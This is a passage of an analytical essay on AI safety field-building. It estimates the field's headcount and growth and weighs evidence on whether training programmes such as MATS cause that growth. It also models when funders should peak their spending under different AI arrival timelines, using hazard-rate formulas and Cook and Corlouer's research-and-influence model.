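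If that is right, AI makes training less attractive because trainees take longer to become useful and a senior researcher's own time becomes more valuable. Suppose AI tools make a senior researcher twice as productive as a new graduate. With k = 0.5, a graduate then has to work for four years instead of two to make up for the time spent mentoring them. In the five-year example with a one-year lag, someone who starts training today can expect almost exactly four years of work, so the field would break even on its first trainee and lose on every later one.

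Some of the evidence doesn't support this. Kidd said that the tools are lowering the minimum technical skill that people need to contribute, and that young people have an advantage because they have used the newest tools constantly. The interviews are also a year old, and coding tools change quickly. Employers' forecasts from late 2025 may already be wrong about which skills AI will leave to people, and a trainee who starts now has to guess which skills will still be useful when the training ends.

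## Does the AI safety field grow by compounding?

In the train-or-research model, a field compounds because the people it trains later train others. The AI safety field has grown, but some newcomers may have come because AI was in the news and jobs were available. Those people would have joined even if nobody in the field had spent time on growth.

### Counting the field

*Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (McAleese, 2022) put the field at 400 full-time equivalents, counting two half-time workers as one. Of these, 300 did technical research and 100 did other work, such as policy. McAleese's next count, in September 2025, was about 600 technical and 500 non-technical workers. He also posted these figures in the comments on *What happened to the only 400 people work in AI safety*.

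McAleese searched for organisations, partly with an AI research tool, and noted when each began. He then guessed how many staff each one currently had from its website, LinkedIn and publications. The technical list had 620 people at 68 active organisations. For 2010 to 2025, exponential curves fitted the technical data best, with organisations growing 24% a year and staff 21%. A straight line fitted the non-technical data well, although growth seemed to speed up around 2023. Straight-line growth isn't compounding, because the field adds the same number of people each year however large it already is.

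McAleese's 2022 model predicted 484 technical workers for 2025, so the new count was 28% above the forecast. This is weak evidence that growth sped up, because the new count also raised the figures for earlier years, such as from fewer than 50 technical researchers in 2016 to more than 100. One commenter extrapolated from these revisions and suggested the true number for 2025 might be 50–100% higher.

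The early figures rose partly because the new count gives each organisation its current staff in every year since it began. Google DeepMind's 30 safety researchers, for example, are counted from 2010. The staff curve therefore rises only when someone founds an organisation, and does not show hiring by existing ones. A commenter who was around in 2015 thought the field then had at most 30 people, not about 50, and McAleese agreed that his own estimate was too high. Reaching 620 people in 2025 required average growth of 29% a year if the field had 50 people in 2015, or 35% if it had 30.

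A researcher at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI objected that McAleese had counted only people at AI safety organisations, which left out many Chinese groups, as well as academics who do safety research under another name. He said his own centre had 18 technical workers, while McAleese had listed 10. McAleese accepted the point about academics and asked for the names of missing organisations. The omissions affect the estimated growth rate only if the missing groups grew at a different rate from the listed ones, and McAleese suspects that academia did grow faster.

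Another reader thought the 2025 figures made the technical curves look S-shaped, as if growth were levelling off. McAleese replied that it was only September, so the data did not yet include organisations founded later that year.

Figures from 2026 are patchier. In a Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, Olson (2026) roughly estimates that the people who work on making AI safe "might fit on a single transatlantic flight", which would be a few hundred. McAleese listed about 90 technical safety staff at Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta combined. *AI safety fieldbuilding*, by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, describes growth from a few dozen people in 2017 to over a thousand in 2025, or 3,000% in eight years. That is 54% a year, but it combines separate counts by different people, and McAleese's revised data already had more than 100 people in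 2016.

Funding has grown faster than any of these headcounts. According to 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety*, donors gave about $9 million to AI safety in 2017. In 2025 the largest funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), gave over $400 million by itself, which implies that total funding grew by at least 61% a year on average. It plans to give over $1 billion in 2026. Its grantmakers say a staff shortage limits how much they can give.

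### Two kinds of growth that look alike

Let N be the number of people in the field and G the person-years it spends on growth each year. Here are the two explanations in their simplest form:

N′ = gG (the field generates its own growth)

N′ = A(t) (outside attention and money bring people in)

In the first model, newcomers can add to G, and the field grows exponentially if it always spends the same share of its time on growth. In the second model, the number of newcomers depends only on A(t), the outside interest in AI. But if outside interest also grows by 21% a year, headcount can follow the same curve, so we cannot tell from the exponential fit to McAleese's data which model is right.

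The models differ in how much one extra person today adds to the field later. If the field generates its own growth at 21% a year, it has 2.6 extra people after five years and 6.7 after ten. If growth comes from outside, the field still has only one extra person.

In the second model, effort spent on growing the field adds nobody, so everyone should do research from the start. Early research is also worth more than later research, because fewer people are doing it. Suppose the field grows by 21% a year whatever anyone does, and that η = 0.5. In five years it will be 2.6 times as large, so even before counting the chance that AI arrives in the meantime, an extra year of research today adds 1.6 times as much as an extra year then.

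Outside interest might bring in applicants while the field's own mentors determine how many of them become researchers. In *AI safety undervalues founders*, Kidd (2025) reported that applications to be a MATS fellow were growing 1.8-fold a year and applications to be a mentor 2.2-fold, while the number of people working in AI safety research grew only 1.25-fold. In a podcast interview, he gave a lower figure for mentors, about 1.5-fold. Finding people who want to join does not seem to be the main limit, so training probably adds more to the field than publicity does. But if many of the new mentors learned their skills as engineers or academics elsewhere, the supply of mentors is also growing partly from outside the field.

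The number of trainees is also a poor guide to growth. At least 2,000 research fellows are expected in 2026, and 80,000 Hours cites an estimate of about 300 more fellows in other kinds of work. A field of 1,100 people that grows by 25% in a year adds 275 people, about one for every eight fellows. Some fellows do more than one fellowship or go back to university, and others take jobs that McAleese's method would miss.

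### Do training programmes cause the growth?

80,000 Hours attributes some of the growth to interest in large language models, but thinks the field would have grown far less without people who worked on recruiting and training. Its main evidence is a survey in which about 60% of respondents named a specific programme or organisation as one of the biggest influences on their career.

*The case for AI safety capacity building work* (Bergal, 2026) describes the survey. Bergal makes grants at Coefficient Giving, which ran it in 2023 and received 329 responses. Respondents listed their top four influences without being prompted. University groups came first, with 25%, followed by 80,000 Hours with 20%.

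The survey is good evidence that these programmes reached many people who now work in the field, but weaker evidence that the programmes caused them to join. Someone who names a university group as a major influence could still have joined without it. Coefficient Giving also chose whom to survey and was funding the programmes that make up the 60%, and it is the main funder of 80,000 Hours. The survey also leaves out people who joined during the surge of interest after 2023, who are the most likely to have joined for reasons unrelated to the programmes.

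Bergal also collected career histories, some of which show compounding directly. Kidd took an introductory course in AI safety, joined the MATS pilot as a trainee and now helps run it. Marius Hobbhahn went through MATS in 2023 and then founded Apollo Research, which had 19 staff in McAleese's count. One Harvard student joined a weekly discussion group and later directed the university's AI safety team. These cases show that trainees sometimes enlarge the field, but they can't show how often, because Bergal picked people who she thinks do important work.

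The most striking example in the 80,000 Hours guide is BlueDot Impact, whose staff of seven has taught online courses to more than 7,000 people. Nearly 1,000 of them now have full-time AI safety jobs. 80,000 Hours assumes that the courses made each of those people about 10% more likely to join the field, and so estimates that BlueDot is responsible for nearly 100 careers. The figure of 1,000 is almost as large as McAleese's count of the whole field, so either he missed a great many people or BlueDot defines an AI safety job much more broadly.

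MATS (2024) surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, and 72 of them (46%) replied. Of the respondents, 78% were doing alignment research, including 29% who worked independently. When asked about their publication, 78% said it "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. But 30% said they would have taken part without a stipend, and people that motivated might well have entered the field anyway.

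Thomas-Walters (2026), in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, used that last figure to argue that MATS may be reporting how well it selects people as the effect of its training. Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist new to AI safety, examined 17 programmes and found that none had published a comparison with similar people who did not take part. Only two gave the response rate for the surveys behind their results.

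She also pointed out that placing someone in a job enlarges the field only if that person would not have got there otherwise and nobody equally good would have filled the job. Programmes usually ask their alumni about the first condition, but none of the 17 had published anything on the second. If employers have plenty of good junior applicants, a programme can place every graduate and add almost nobody to the field.

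Thomas-Walters proposed comparing applicants who just got in with those who just missed out. Programmes already have the application scores, and many outcomes are public. Most cohorts are too small for one programme to do this alone, so several would have to pool their data. A commenter objected that a programme's value may come mainly from its best few participants, who have no close match among rejected applicants. Thomas-Walters replied that such people are also the most likely to succeed without a programme.

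Kidd replied that MATS mainly tries to get talented people into the field sooner. In the MATS survey, 24% of alumni said the programme had brought their publication forward by at least a month. Bringing someone in six months early adds six months of work if growth comes from outside the field, and more if that person starts training others six months earlier. Kidd also said Coefficient Giving had investigated MATS's impact in detail, but it has not published the results.

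Overall, the evidence supports some self-generated growth. It does not show whether that accounts for a tenth of the total or most of it.

### When the field runs out of room

Cotton-Barratt's 2015 model of movement growth tracks how much people know about a movement and how favourably they view it. As more people hear of it, the movement can end up in one of four states. It can collapse because people turn against it, settle at the size of a committed minority while others oppose it, become socially normal, or reach saturation, where it has enough people to do all the useful work.

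If a movement's final size is fixed, recruiting people early makes its later growth happen sooner. Cotton-Barratt imagined a movement of 10,000 people that gains 10 a day and will eventually reach 100,000. Ten extra recruits put it one day ahead. In effect, the movement replaces a day at its present size with a day at its final size. That adds 90,000 person-days of work, or about 25 years per extra recruit. If the movement will only reach 20,000, each extra recruit adds about 2.5 years.

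With AI, the size that matters is the field's size when the AI arrives. By McAleese's figures, the field has 620 technical workers and grows 21% a year, so it is now adding people at a rate of about 118 a year. If all of that growth is self-generated, one extra person puts the field 1/118 of a year ahead, or three days. If the AI arrives in exactly five years, the field will have 988 more people than today, and the recruit is worth 988/118 = 8.4 person-years. If it arrives in 12 years, the recruit is worth 46 person-years. If the growth comes from outside the field instead, the recruit adds only their own 5 or 12 years of work.

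Saturation can reduce a recruit's value below those years. If the field levels off at twice its present size, the same formula gives at most 620/118 = 5.3 person-years, however late the AI arrives, because an early recruit mostly takes a place that someone else would have filled later.

Cotton-Barratt thought effective altruism could not saturate because it would never run out of useful things to do. A commenter on Cotton-Barratt's paper replied that growth could still level off once the movement had reached everyone likely to join. Rising applications to MATS suggest that AI safety has not yet reached that point.

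The model assumes that people inside the movement drive most of its growth. Cotton-Barratt warned that an extra member today could matter much less in the long run if growth came from outside, for instance from a new technology, a political event or a related movement. All three probably contribute to the growth of AI safety.

He also thought that work on existential risk was attracting too little attention because it had produced too little credible research. If so, research is itself a way to recruit people, and an early researcher can have a compounding effect without training anyone. This effect was probably more important in 2015 than it is now, when AI safety papers regularly appear at leading conferences.

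His advice about controversy also changes if AI arrives soon. In one of his examples, a stunt brings 300 people into the movement of 10,000 but deters 1% of those who might otherwise join. If the movement would eventually reach a million, it loses 10,000 members. But if AI arrives in five years and the movement is still gaining 10 people a day, it loses about 180 of the 18,250 people who would have joined by then, fewer than the 300 it gained.

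### Does fast growth lower quality?

In a 2017 foreword, Cotton-Barratt wrote that he had left out the effort of communication and coordination, which increases as a movement grows, so a movement twice the size might have much less than twice the value. Some problems might be best handled by a small community of people who are very well suited to them.

Kidd thinks the worry about dilution is overblown. Funders and advanced programmes can keep their standards high even if introductory courses attract weaker candidates. Most smart people do not work on AI safety, so new recruits need not be worse than current researchers. Even if average quality did fall, he expects the larger field to achieve more in total.

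Several people who replied to *AI safety undervalues founders* disagreed. One said that the typical MATS participant had become weaker over the last few cohorts, and that half could not explain by the end of the program why AI might threaten human existence. Kidd answered that MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 but 4.3% in summer 2025, and that mentor ratings and coding scores had risen. The critic was not reassured, because tougher competition also attracts people who are good at getting selected.

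They may both be right, since they care about different qualities. Someone who attended the fourth and eighth MATS programmes found fewer very weak participants in the eighth, but also fewer who were deeply impressive. Most were worried about existential risk, though some seemed never to have thought about it. Another commenter suggested that the early cohorts had drawn on people who had cared about AI safety for years, most of whom had now been through the programme. If so, the field has used up much of one pool of recruits, even though applicant numbers are still rising.

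Another reply compared this to "Eternal September", early internet users' name for the point when newcomers began arriving faster than they could learn a forum's customs. If nobody leaves, a field that grows by 25% a year always has 20% of its people in their first year, and one that doubles every year has 50%. Faster growth therefore leaves fewer experienced people to teach each newcomer.

Recruits can also end up making AI more capable. One former recruiter said his clearest effect on anyone was on a person he persuaded to work on AI safety, who took a capabilities job at OpenAI a few months later. In the 2024 MATS survey, only 1.4% of respondents worked on AI capabilities. In a reply to *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, someone from MATS cited less favourable data from later careers, with eight alumni in safety roles for every one in capabilities. He still thought this ratio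 was far better than break-even, because safety has so few researchers that adding one makes a much bigger difference there than in capabilities.

A commenter on the same post raised a bigger objection: concern about existential risk helped lead to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, so movement building may have done more harm than good. Bergal replied that anyone who blames movement building for those companies should also credit it for the whole movement to prevent AI catastrophe. She doubts that a slower start would have gained much useful time. Neither side has measured the effect, but it matters a great deal to the case for growth because compounding would multiply any harm as well as any benefit.

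### Observed growth and all-out growth

The observed growth rate is not the all-out rate g in the switch rule, because most people spend most of their time on other things and some newcomers arrive without the field's help. If s is the share of the field's time spent on growth, o is the yearly inflow from outside as a fraction of the field, and a is the fraction who leave each year, then

observed growth rate = s·g + o − a.

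Staff growth of 21% a year is equivalent to a continuous rate of 19%. The share s is harder to estimate. MATS, Constellation and the London Initiative for Safe AI, which train or host researchers, employ 48 of the 620 technical workers on McAleese's list, or 8%. That count leaves out mentors, who mostly work elsewhere. Bergal's team, which funds field growth at Coefficient Giving, gave away over $150 million in 2025, equal to about 38% of the organisation's AI safety giving. But some of that money went to other causes, and grants pay for much besides people's time.

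The table shows the values of g that these figures imply.

| Share of time spent on growth | All growth self-generated | Half from outside | Half from outside, and 10% leave each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 238% | 119% | 181% |
| 20% | 95% | 48% | 73% |
| 38% | 50% | 25% | 38% |

If 90% of the growth comes from outside the field, the field spends 38% of its time on growth, and nobody leaves, then g is only 5%. So g can be far above or far below the observed rate. If nobody leaves, the two are equal only when the share of growth that the field generates itself matches the share of time it spends on growth.

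The highest values in the table are not believable as all-out rates, because they assume that the thousandth person to switch to training would add as many newcomers as the first. The best mentors and most promising trainees are probably already taking part. In the earlier mentoring example with a three-year training lag, growth could be at most 24% a year. The technical field has grown almost that fast even though most of its people were not mentoring. Either mentors can train more people than in that example, or training takes less than three years, or many newcomers learn their skills elsewhere.

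A planner who used the observed 19% for g would stop training when the expected wait for AI fell to 5.3 years. If g is 50%, training remains worthwhile until the wait falls to two years, and if g is 5%, training should have stopped when the wait was 20 years.

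## When does effort peak before the expected arrival date, and when does it keep rising?

A field that trains people has to estimate g, while a fund has to estimate r, the yearly rate at which its unspent money grows. Under the rule derived earlier, the fund's best spending rises while the hazard (the yearly chance of arrival, given none so far) is below r and falls once the hazard is above r. The peak can come well before the expected arrival date or long after it, depending on how quickly the hazard climbs to r.

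### The dividing line

Weibull timelines make the comparison easy. Their hazard is (k/L)(t/L)^(k−1), and their mean is µ = L·Γ(1 + 1/k), where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. If k is above 1, the hazard keeps rising, so spending peaks before µ whenever the hazard at µ is above r. Setting t = µ and multiplying both sides by µ turns this condition into

**r·µ < k·Γ(1 + 1/k)^k.**

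The left side is the growth rate times the expected wait, so 25% growth and a five-year wait give 0.25 × 5 = 1.25. The right side depends only on k. A higher k means a more confident forecast, with likely arrival dates closer to the mean. The last three columns below are for 25% growth and a five-year expected wait.

| k | Peak comes before the mean if r·µ is below | Standard deviation of arrival date | Peak | Chance of reaching the peak before arrival |
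|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.57 | 2.6 years | Year 4.0 | 61% |
| 3 | 2.14 | 1.8 years | Year 3.8 | 73% |
| 4 | 2.70 | 1.4 years | Year 3.9 | 79% |
| 10 | 6.07 | 0.6 years | Year 4.2 | 90% |

A more confident forecast hardly changes the date of the peak here, but it makes the funder much likelier to get there.

If k = 1, the hazard is a constant 1/µ and spending has no peak partway through. Spending falls from the start if r·µ is below 1, rises until the AI arrives if r·µ is above 1, and stays level if r·µ equals 1.

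The expected wait µ affects the timing of the peak much more than k does. With k = 2, the peak comes at 2rµ²/π, so doubling the expected wait quadruples the time to the peak. The funder reaches the peak before AI arrives with probability exp[−(rµ)²/π]. The next table keeps k = 2 and 25% growth, and the last column uses a returns exponent η of 0.5.

| Expected arrival | Peak | Chance of reaching the peak | Planned rise in spending by the peak |
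|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | Year 1.4 | 84% | 1.4-fold |
| 5 years | Year 4.0 | 61% | 2.7-fold |
| 6.3 years | Year 6.3 | 46% | 4.8-fold |
| 10 years | Year 15.9 | 14% | 53-fold |

The dividing line is a mean arrival time of 6.3 years. With a mean of 10 years, the funder starts by spending less than 3% of the fund a year and plans to raise spending for almost 16 years, then cut it. But 86% of the time, the AI arrives while spending is still rising. Someone looking back would then see only a rise, and could not tell whether the funder had ever planned to cut back.

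Forecasters usually publish medians, and the condition is simpler when written in terms of the median. For a Weibull curve with shape parameter k, spending peaks before the median arrival date if the growth rate r times the median is below 0.69k. The 0.69 is ln 2, which appears because AI has a 50% chance of arriving by the median date. With k = 2 and Ord's 12-year median, growth must be below 11.6% a year. A fund that earns 5% a year should peak after 5.2 years, and there is an 88% chance that AI will not have arrived by then. A fund that earns 20% should peak after 20.8 years, when that chance is only 12%.

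### Donations and the growth rate

In these formulas, r is the return on money that a funder saves. It excludes new donations that would arrive anyway, because saving does not increase them. Total funding for a cause can therefore grow quickly while r stays low.

Steady donations change the end of the hump. Suppose 10 units a year come in on top of the 100-unit fund in the five-year example, with η = 0.5. Spending starts at 20 units a year instead of 14.5 and still peaks at year 4.0, at 54 units a year. It falls to 10 shortly after year 9 and stays there, because the fund is empty and only each year's donations are left to spend. In the retirement model of Huang and colleagues, someone with a pension likewise has a date when savings run out. If donations grow, spending can fall while the fund runs down and then rise again with the donations.

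Research on households also suggests that outside income affects the shape of spending over time. *Can Mortality Risk Explain the Consumption Hump?* (Feigenbaum, 2008) found that the risk of dying could by itself produce a hump in spending of about the size and timing seen in the data, but that it no longer could once Social Security was added to the model.

### Slower growth and discounting bring the peak forward

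If growth slows, the funder gains less from waiting. On the five-year timeline with k = 2, effort peaks at year 3.2 if growth stays at 20%. It peaks at year 2.5 if growth instead falls towards 8.5%, as Cook and Corlouer assumed, and the remaining gap closes at a continuous rate of 20% a year.

A discount rate d moves the peak to the date when the hazard equals r − d. With the 2% rate that Cook and Corlouer chose, the peak in this example moves earlier again, to year 2.2. Huang and colleagues quote the economist Irving Fisher, who made a similar point about households in 1930 when he wrote that the shortness of life makes people more impatient.

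### Nearsightedness pushes it back

Ord guesses that nearsightedness could make research more than ten times as valuable near the end of a roughly 30-year wait as at the start. A tenfold gain over 30 years is growth of ln(10)/30 = 0.077, or 7.7% a year.

Let n be this yearly gain in the value of research. A funder who waits a year then has more money and also gets more from each unit of research, so spending grows at

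(r + n − h)/(1 − η)

and peaks when h = r + n. In the five-year example, the hazard has to reach 32.7% instead of 25%, which moves the peak from year 4.0 to year 5.2. That is just past the expected arrival date, and the chance of reaching it is 43%. The dividing line moves from a mean of 6.3 years to one of 4.8.

This calculation assumes that research becomes more valuable as the calendar advances, regardless of when the AI arrives. Some of Ord's reasons fit that assumption, such as his point that people may later build tools that make the same research easier. But his main reason is that people see a threat more clearly as it gets closer. By that reasoning, research done two years before arrival is worth the same whether the AI arrives in year 3 or year 30.

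To model distance, suppose that research done s years before arrival is worth e^(−ns) as much as research done at the last moment. Research at date t then has the expected value

W(t) = ∫ p(T)·e^(−n(T−t)) dT, taken over all arrival dates T after t,

where p(T) is the arrival density. Spending peaks when p(t)/W(t) = r + n. With Ord's 7.7%, this happens at year 4.3, so the peak hardly moves and stays before the expected arrival date.

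The gap between 4.3 and 5.2 comes from different assumptions about late arrivals. In the calendar version, research done in year 5 keeps its advantage over research done today even if the AI arrives in year 15. In the distance version, both lose value the longer the AI takes to arrive, and much of the year-5 research is also too early. Ord's description is closer to the distance version. Nearsightedness is therefore a weaker reason for a short-timeline funder to delay than the first calculation suggests.

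### Work that goes out of date

The formula for W(t) also describes research that loses value as it ages, with n as the yearly rate of loss. At n = 0, research never loses value, W(t) equals the survival probability S(t), and spending peaks when h = r. The other extreme is the earlier case of work that is useful only if the AI arrives immediately afterwards. The table covers the rates in between.

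| Yearly rate of loss | Value left after a year | Peak in the five-year example | Chance of reaching the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | Year 4.0 | 61% |
| 3% | 97% | Year 4.1 | 58% |
| 7.7% | 93% | Year 4.3 | 55% |
| 50% | 61% | Year 5.3 | 41% |
| Useful only at the time | 0% | Year 6.4 | 27% |

Cook and Corlouer guessed a rate of 3% for research in their main model and 50% in their second model for direct work, such as putting safety ideas into current systems or asking AI developers and policymakers for favours. If these guesses are right, a funder should spend on lasting research first and on perishable work more than a year later.

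Planned spending peaks at year 6.4, although the arrival density is highest at year 4.0. The density is only 28% lower at year 6.4, while money held from year 4.0 until then has grown by 84%, so each dollar set aside for the later year buys much more. As long as money grows at all, the peak for fully perishable work comes after the most likely arrival date.

In every version of Cook and Corlouer's second model, the heaviest direct work starts after the likeliest arrival date. They explained that the movement is still growing faster than the probability of arrival is falling. Their growth rate falls from 40% to 20% a year and no lower. On a log-normal curve fitted to their shortest timeline, with even odds of arrival by 2030 and a 75% chance by 2040, the probability density never falls faster than about 14% a year. For fully perishable work, the simple rule would therefore give no peak, even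 after adding their 2% discount rate. Any later decline in their schedules must come from something else, such as the S-shaped success curve or the end of the calculation.

### Danger spread over a period

All of these cases assume that research matters only at the moment the AI arrives. If the danger lasts for a while, early research has another advantage, because it also protects against the danger still to come.

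Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models an AI company that divides its computing power between capability research, safety research and customers. The period of danger starts with an Automated Coder and ends with AI that beats top experts, which takes 18 months at full speed. Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces the hazard at every later moment. In Gan's main scenario, the best plan for moving compute from customers to safety is front-loaded, meaning that the ratio of safety compute to customer compute falls over time. At a set limit on the services customers lose, this cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the danger is lower to begin with. (The starting probabilities are assumptions.)

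Safety research can grow even as the ratio falls, because it can get a shrinking share of a growing total. Compute doubles every six months in the scenario, so it grows eightfold in 18 months. Gan also finds that the result can fail if safety research becomes more productive quickly enough. This rise in productivity is the same force as nearsightedness in the fund model.

When a fund should start cutting its spending depends on how long the danger lasts. Suppose the danger stays constant until a known end date, and each piece of research removes a small fraction of the danger still to come. When D years remain, the value of new research is proportional to D, so it falls at a rate of 1/D a year. Spending should rise while 1/D is below the fund's growth rate, r, and fall after that. A fund that grows at 25% a year would start cutting back four years before the end. If the whole period lasts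 only 18 months, that fund's spending should fall from the first day. If most of the danger comes late, as it does when risk rises with capability, spending should stay high for longer.

### When the date is known

If a funder knows the arrival date, the hazard is zero and spending grows at r/(1 − η) until that date. With r = 25% and η = 0.5, spending grows continuously at 50% a year, a 12-fold rise over five years. If money earns nothing (r = 0), spending stays level, because the only remaining concern is diminishing returns, which even spending limits.

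Teams with a deadline may also work harder at the end for a reason unrelated to interest. *Projects with uncertain requirements and deadlines* (Külpmann, 2025) models a team that does not know how much work its project needs. Each member's cost rises with the square of effort, which corresponds to η = 0.5. Patient members never reduce their effort over time. Even impatient members always increase their effort just before the deadline, because they still want to do about as much work in total and have less time to do it.

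This last-minute rush probably does not carry over to AI safety. In Külpmann's model, a team gets its reward as soon as it has done enough work. Külpmann notes that a 2017 model by Georgiadis has no such rush because the reward comes only at the deadline. Safety research in the fund model also pays off only when the AI arrives, so the case for a late rise in spending depends on money growing rather than on the deadline.

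A funder might learn the arrival date only shortly beforehand. Cook and Corlouer call this a fire alarm and guess that it would come about six months before arrival. In the five-year example with η = 0.5, the fund still has about 85 units at year 4, when planned spending peaks at 39 a year. If the alarm came then, the funder would spend at a rate of about 170 a year, more than four times the planned peak.

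Extra spending after the alarm might produce little additional research. Cook and Corlouer guess that the returns exponent for research drops to 0.05 after the alarm, partly because panic would waste effort and the most useful work might be possible only inside secure facilities. With that exponent, spending four times as much produces only about 7% more research.

### When the hazard stays below the growth rate

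Spending also keeps rising if the hazard never reaches r. People who agree about r can still disagree about the shape of the best plan because they expect the AI at different times. The table applies the rule to the average hazards calculated earlier from four forecasts made in 2026.

| Forecast | If money grows at 5% a year | If money grows at 15% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Expert panel | Rises throughout | Rises throughout |
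| Ord | Rises for 3 years, falls until year 12, then rises | Rises throughout |
| Kokotajlo, March | Falls until at least 2037 | Rises until 2029, falls until 2033, then rises |
| AI Futures Project, November | Falls from the start | Falls from the start |

The timing of the changes in direction is only as precise as the forecast dates, because a smooth hazard would cross r somewhere within the forecast periods. The November forecast extends only to 2028.

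At 5% growth, the panel's forecast and the November forecast lead to opposite plans. No feasible adjustment for nearsightedness or discounting would reconcile them, because the November hazard of at least 38% a year is too far above r. At 15% growth, the "rises throughout" entries make sense only if growth slows or the funder discounts late arrivals. Otherwise no best plan exists, because the hazards from the panel and from Ord eventually fall well below the threshold ηr, which is 4.5% for η = 0.3.

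### A second rise

Under log-normal timelines, spending can rise, fall and then rise again. *On the hazard rate of the lognormal distribution* (Sweet, 1990) shows that the log-normal hazard always peaks at a finite date. If r is below the peak hazard, the hazard crosses r twice, which produces this pattern, but if r is above it, spending never stops rising.

In the earlier example with Ord's 12-year median and 5% growth, spending at η = 0.5 rises by only 14% before peaking at year 2.5. It then falls by 43% before starting to rise again at about year 28. There is about a 20% chance that the AI will not have arrived by then.

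A small discount rate makes the second rise almost irrelevant. At 2%, the peak comes earlier, at year 1.5, and the second rise does not start until about year 74, when there is only a 3% chance that the AI has still not arrived. An optimal plan also exists when η = 0.3, because 2% is more than ηr. A funder who uses log-normal timelines can therefore treat the second rise as a reason to keep some money in reserve for a long wait, but hardly as a spending schedule.

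*Stochastic Processes with Modified Lognormal Distribution Featuring Flexible Upper Tail* offers a way to remove the second rise.

The 2025 paper adds a parameter that changes the tail of the curve. At one setting, the far-future hazard settles at a constant instead of falling to zero, and if that constant is above r, spending never rises again. The paper calls the ordinary log-normal unsuitable for failure times because its hazard eventually falls. That objection is sensible for machines that wear out but weaker for AI forecasts, where the hazard can fall simply because a long wait makes predictions of later arrival more credible.

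Plans for labour can also return to building capacity later on. In a reply under *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, its author applied the post's log-normal model to labour, with a 20% return on building capacity and a median date of 2050. The best plan put everyone into building capacity until 2050, used about 30% of each decade's labour for research until 2080, and then went back almost entirely to building capacity. He was not sure his modelling was correct, but the pattern makes sense because, on a log-normal timeline, the expected time left before AI arrives eventually grows, which makes recruits worth training again.

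### Money and people together

On timelines where the expected remaining time keeps falling, research labour levels off, while spending peaks and then declines. In the five-year example with η = 0.5, spending under the best plan falls by 64% between years 4 and 8. If the money mostly pays salaries, a funder who followed this plan would have to lay off most of the researchers just after the field had finished training them.

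The spending rule does not account for this because it treats each year's research as a separate purchase. If hiring and training are expensive, the funder should accept a lower peak and keep people on longer. Spending on computing power and short contracts can follow the hump more closely, since cutting it later wastes no training.

The table brings the conditions together. Except in the last two rows, it describes spending from a fund.

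| Condition | Shape of the best plan | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard starts above r and stays there | Front-loaded | Highest at the start |
| Constant hazard (k = 1) | Front-loaded if the hazard is above r, level if equal, rising if below | No interior peak |
| Hazard starts below r and keeps rising past it | Hump-shaped | Peaks when h = r; for Weibull timelines, before the mean if r·µ < k·Γ(1 + 1/k)^k |
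| Growth slows, or the funder discounts late arrivals | Hump-shaped, with an earlier peak | Peaks when h = r − d, using the current r |
| Research gains value at rate n as the calendar advances | Hump-shaped, with a later peak | Peaks when h = r + n |
| Work is useful only at the time | Hump-shaped, with a later peak | Peaks after the likeliest arrival date, when the density is falling at rate r |
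| Even danger over a period with a known end | Front-loaded if the period is shorter than 1/r, otherwise hump-shaped | Peaks 1/r years before the end |
| Known arrival date | Rising | Highest just before arrival |
| Hazard always below r | Rising | Highest just before arrival |
| Log-normal timeline, with r below the highest hazard | Hump-shaped, then rising again | Peaks at the first crossing of r, rises again after the second |
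| People who can train others, with nobody leaving | Research rises, then levels off | Levels off when m(t) = 1/g |
| People who can train others, with some leaving | Research rises, then falls | Falls once the field stops replacing those who leave |

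## What have published numerical models found?

Research on AI safety helps only if the companies that build AI use it. The formulas so far have ignored this, but Cook and Corlouer included it in their full model, which they solved by computer. They found that funders should usually spend between 5% and 35% of their money a year. The actual rate at the time was at most 3%.

### The main model

Cook and Corlouer's funder buys research and influence. Research is what people would need in order to make AI safe if they had complete control over it. Influence is the control they actually have over AI development, for instance through personal contacts or policy. With Cook's best guesses filled in, the equations are

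M′ = rM − x_R − x_I

R′ = x_R^0.3 − 0.03R

I′ = c(t) · x_I^0.2 · I^0.3 − 0.25I

M is the fund, R the stock of research and I the stock of influence. The funder spends x_R a year on research and x_I on influence. Influence has a half-life of only 2.8 years, because the companies that listen to safety researchers may fall behind others. The factor I^0.3 makes further influence cheaper as influence grows, while c(t) reduces how much influence a dollar buys as more groups compete to shape AI. Cook set c(t) at 1 for 2015, 0.9 for 2017 and 0.6 for 2022, with an eventual floor of 0.02.

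Research and influence combine into preparedness, Y:

Y = (0.6R^0.3 + 0.4I^0.3)^(1/0.3)

Each can partly make up for a lack of the other. The probability of success, if the AI arrives when preparedness is Y, follows the S-shaped logistic curve

Q = 1/(1 + e^(−l(Y − Y₀))),

where Y₀ is the preparedness that gives even odds and l sets how steep the curve is. (The copy on the website of the Center on Long-Term Risk, which helped to fund the work, prints only the denominator. That is always above 1, so it cannot be a probability.) The funder maximises the average of Q over all possible arrival dates, with a 2% discount rate.

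The table gives the three levels of difficulty that Cook and Corlouer tried. The third column follows from the logistic curve, on which going from a success probability q to even odds takes ln[(1 − q)/q]/l extra units of preparedness. The last three columns show the average share of the fund to spend each year from 2022 to 2030, for three median arrival dates.

| Difficulty | Chance of success if AI had come in 2022 | Extra preparedness for even odds | Median 2030 | Median 2040 | Median 2050 |
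|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (l = 0.20) | 25% | 5.5 units | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium (l = 0.10) | 10% | 22 units | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard (l = 0.05) | 4% | 64 units | 35% | 6–8% | 5–9% |

The bottom row shows ranges because the post's figures vary from one part to another. In every case, about half of the money goes to research and half to influence.

In Cook and Corlouer's model, earlier AI arrival calls for faster spending at every level of difficulty. A harder problem calls for slower spending if the median arrival date is 2040 or 2050, but faster spending if it is 2030. The slower spending is probably because a funder far from the steep part of the curve does better to let the money grow first. Cook and Corlouer did not explain the reversal, and it may be partly an artefact, because their solver does not always find the best plan.

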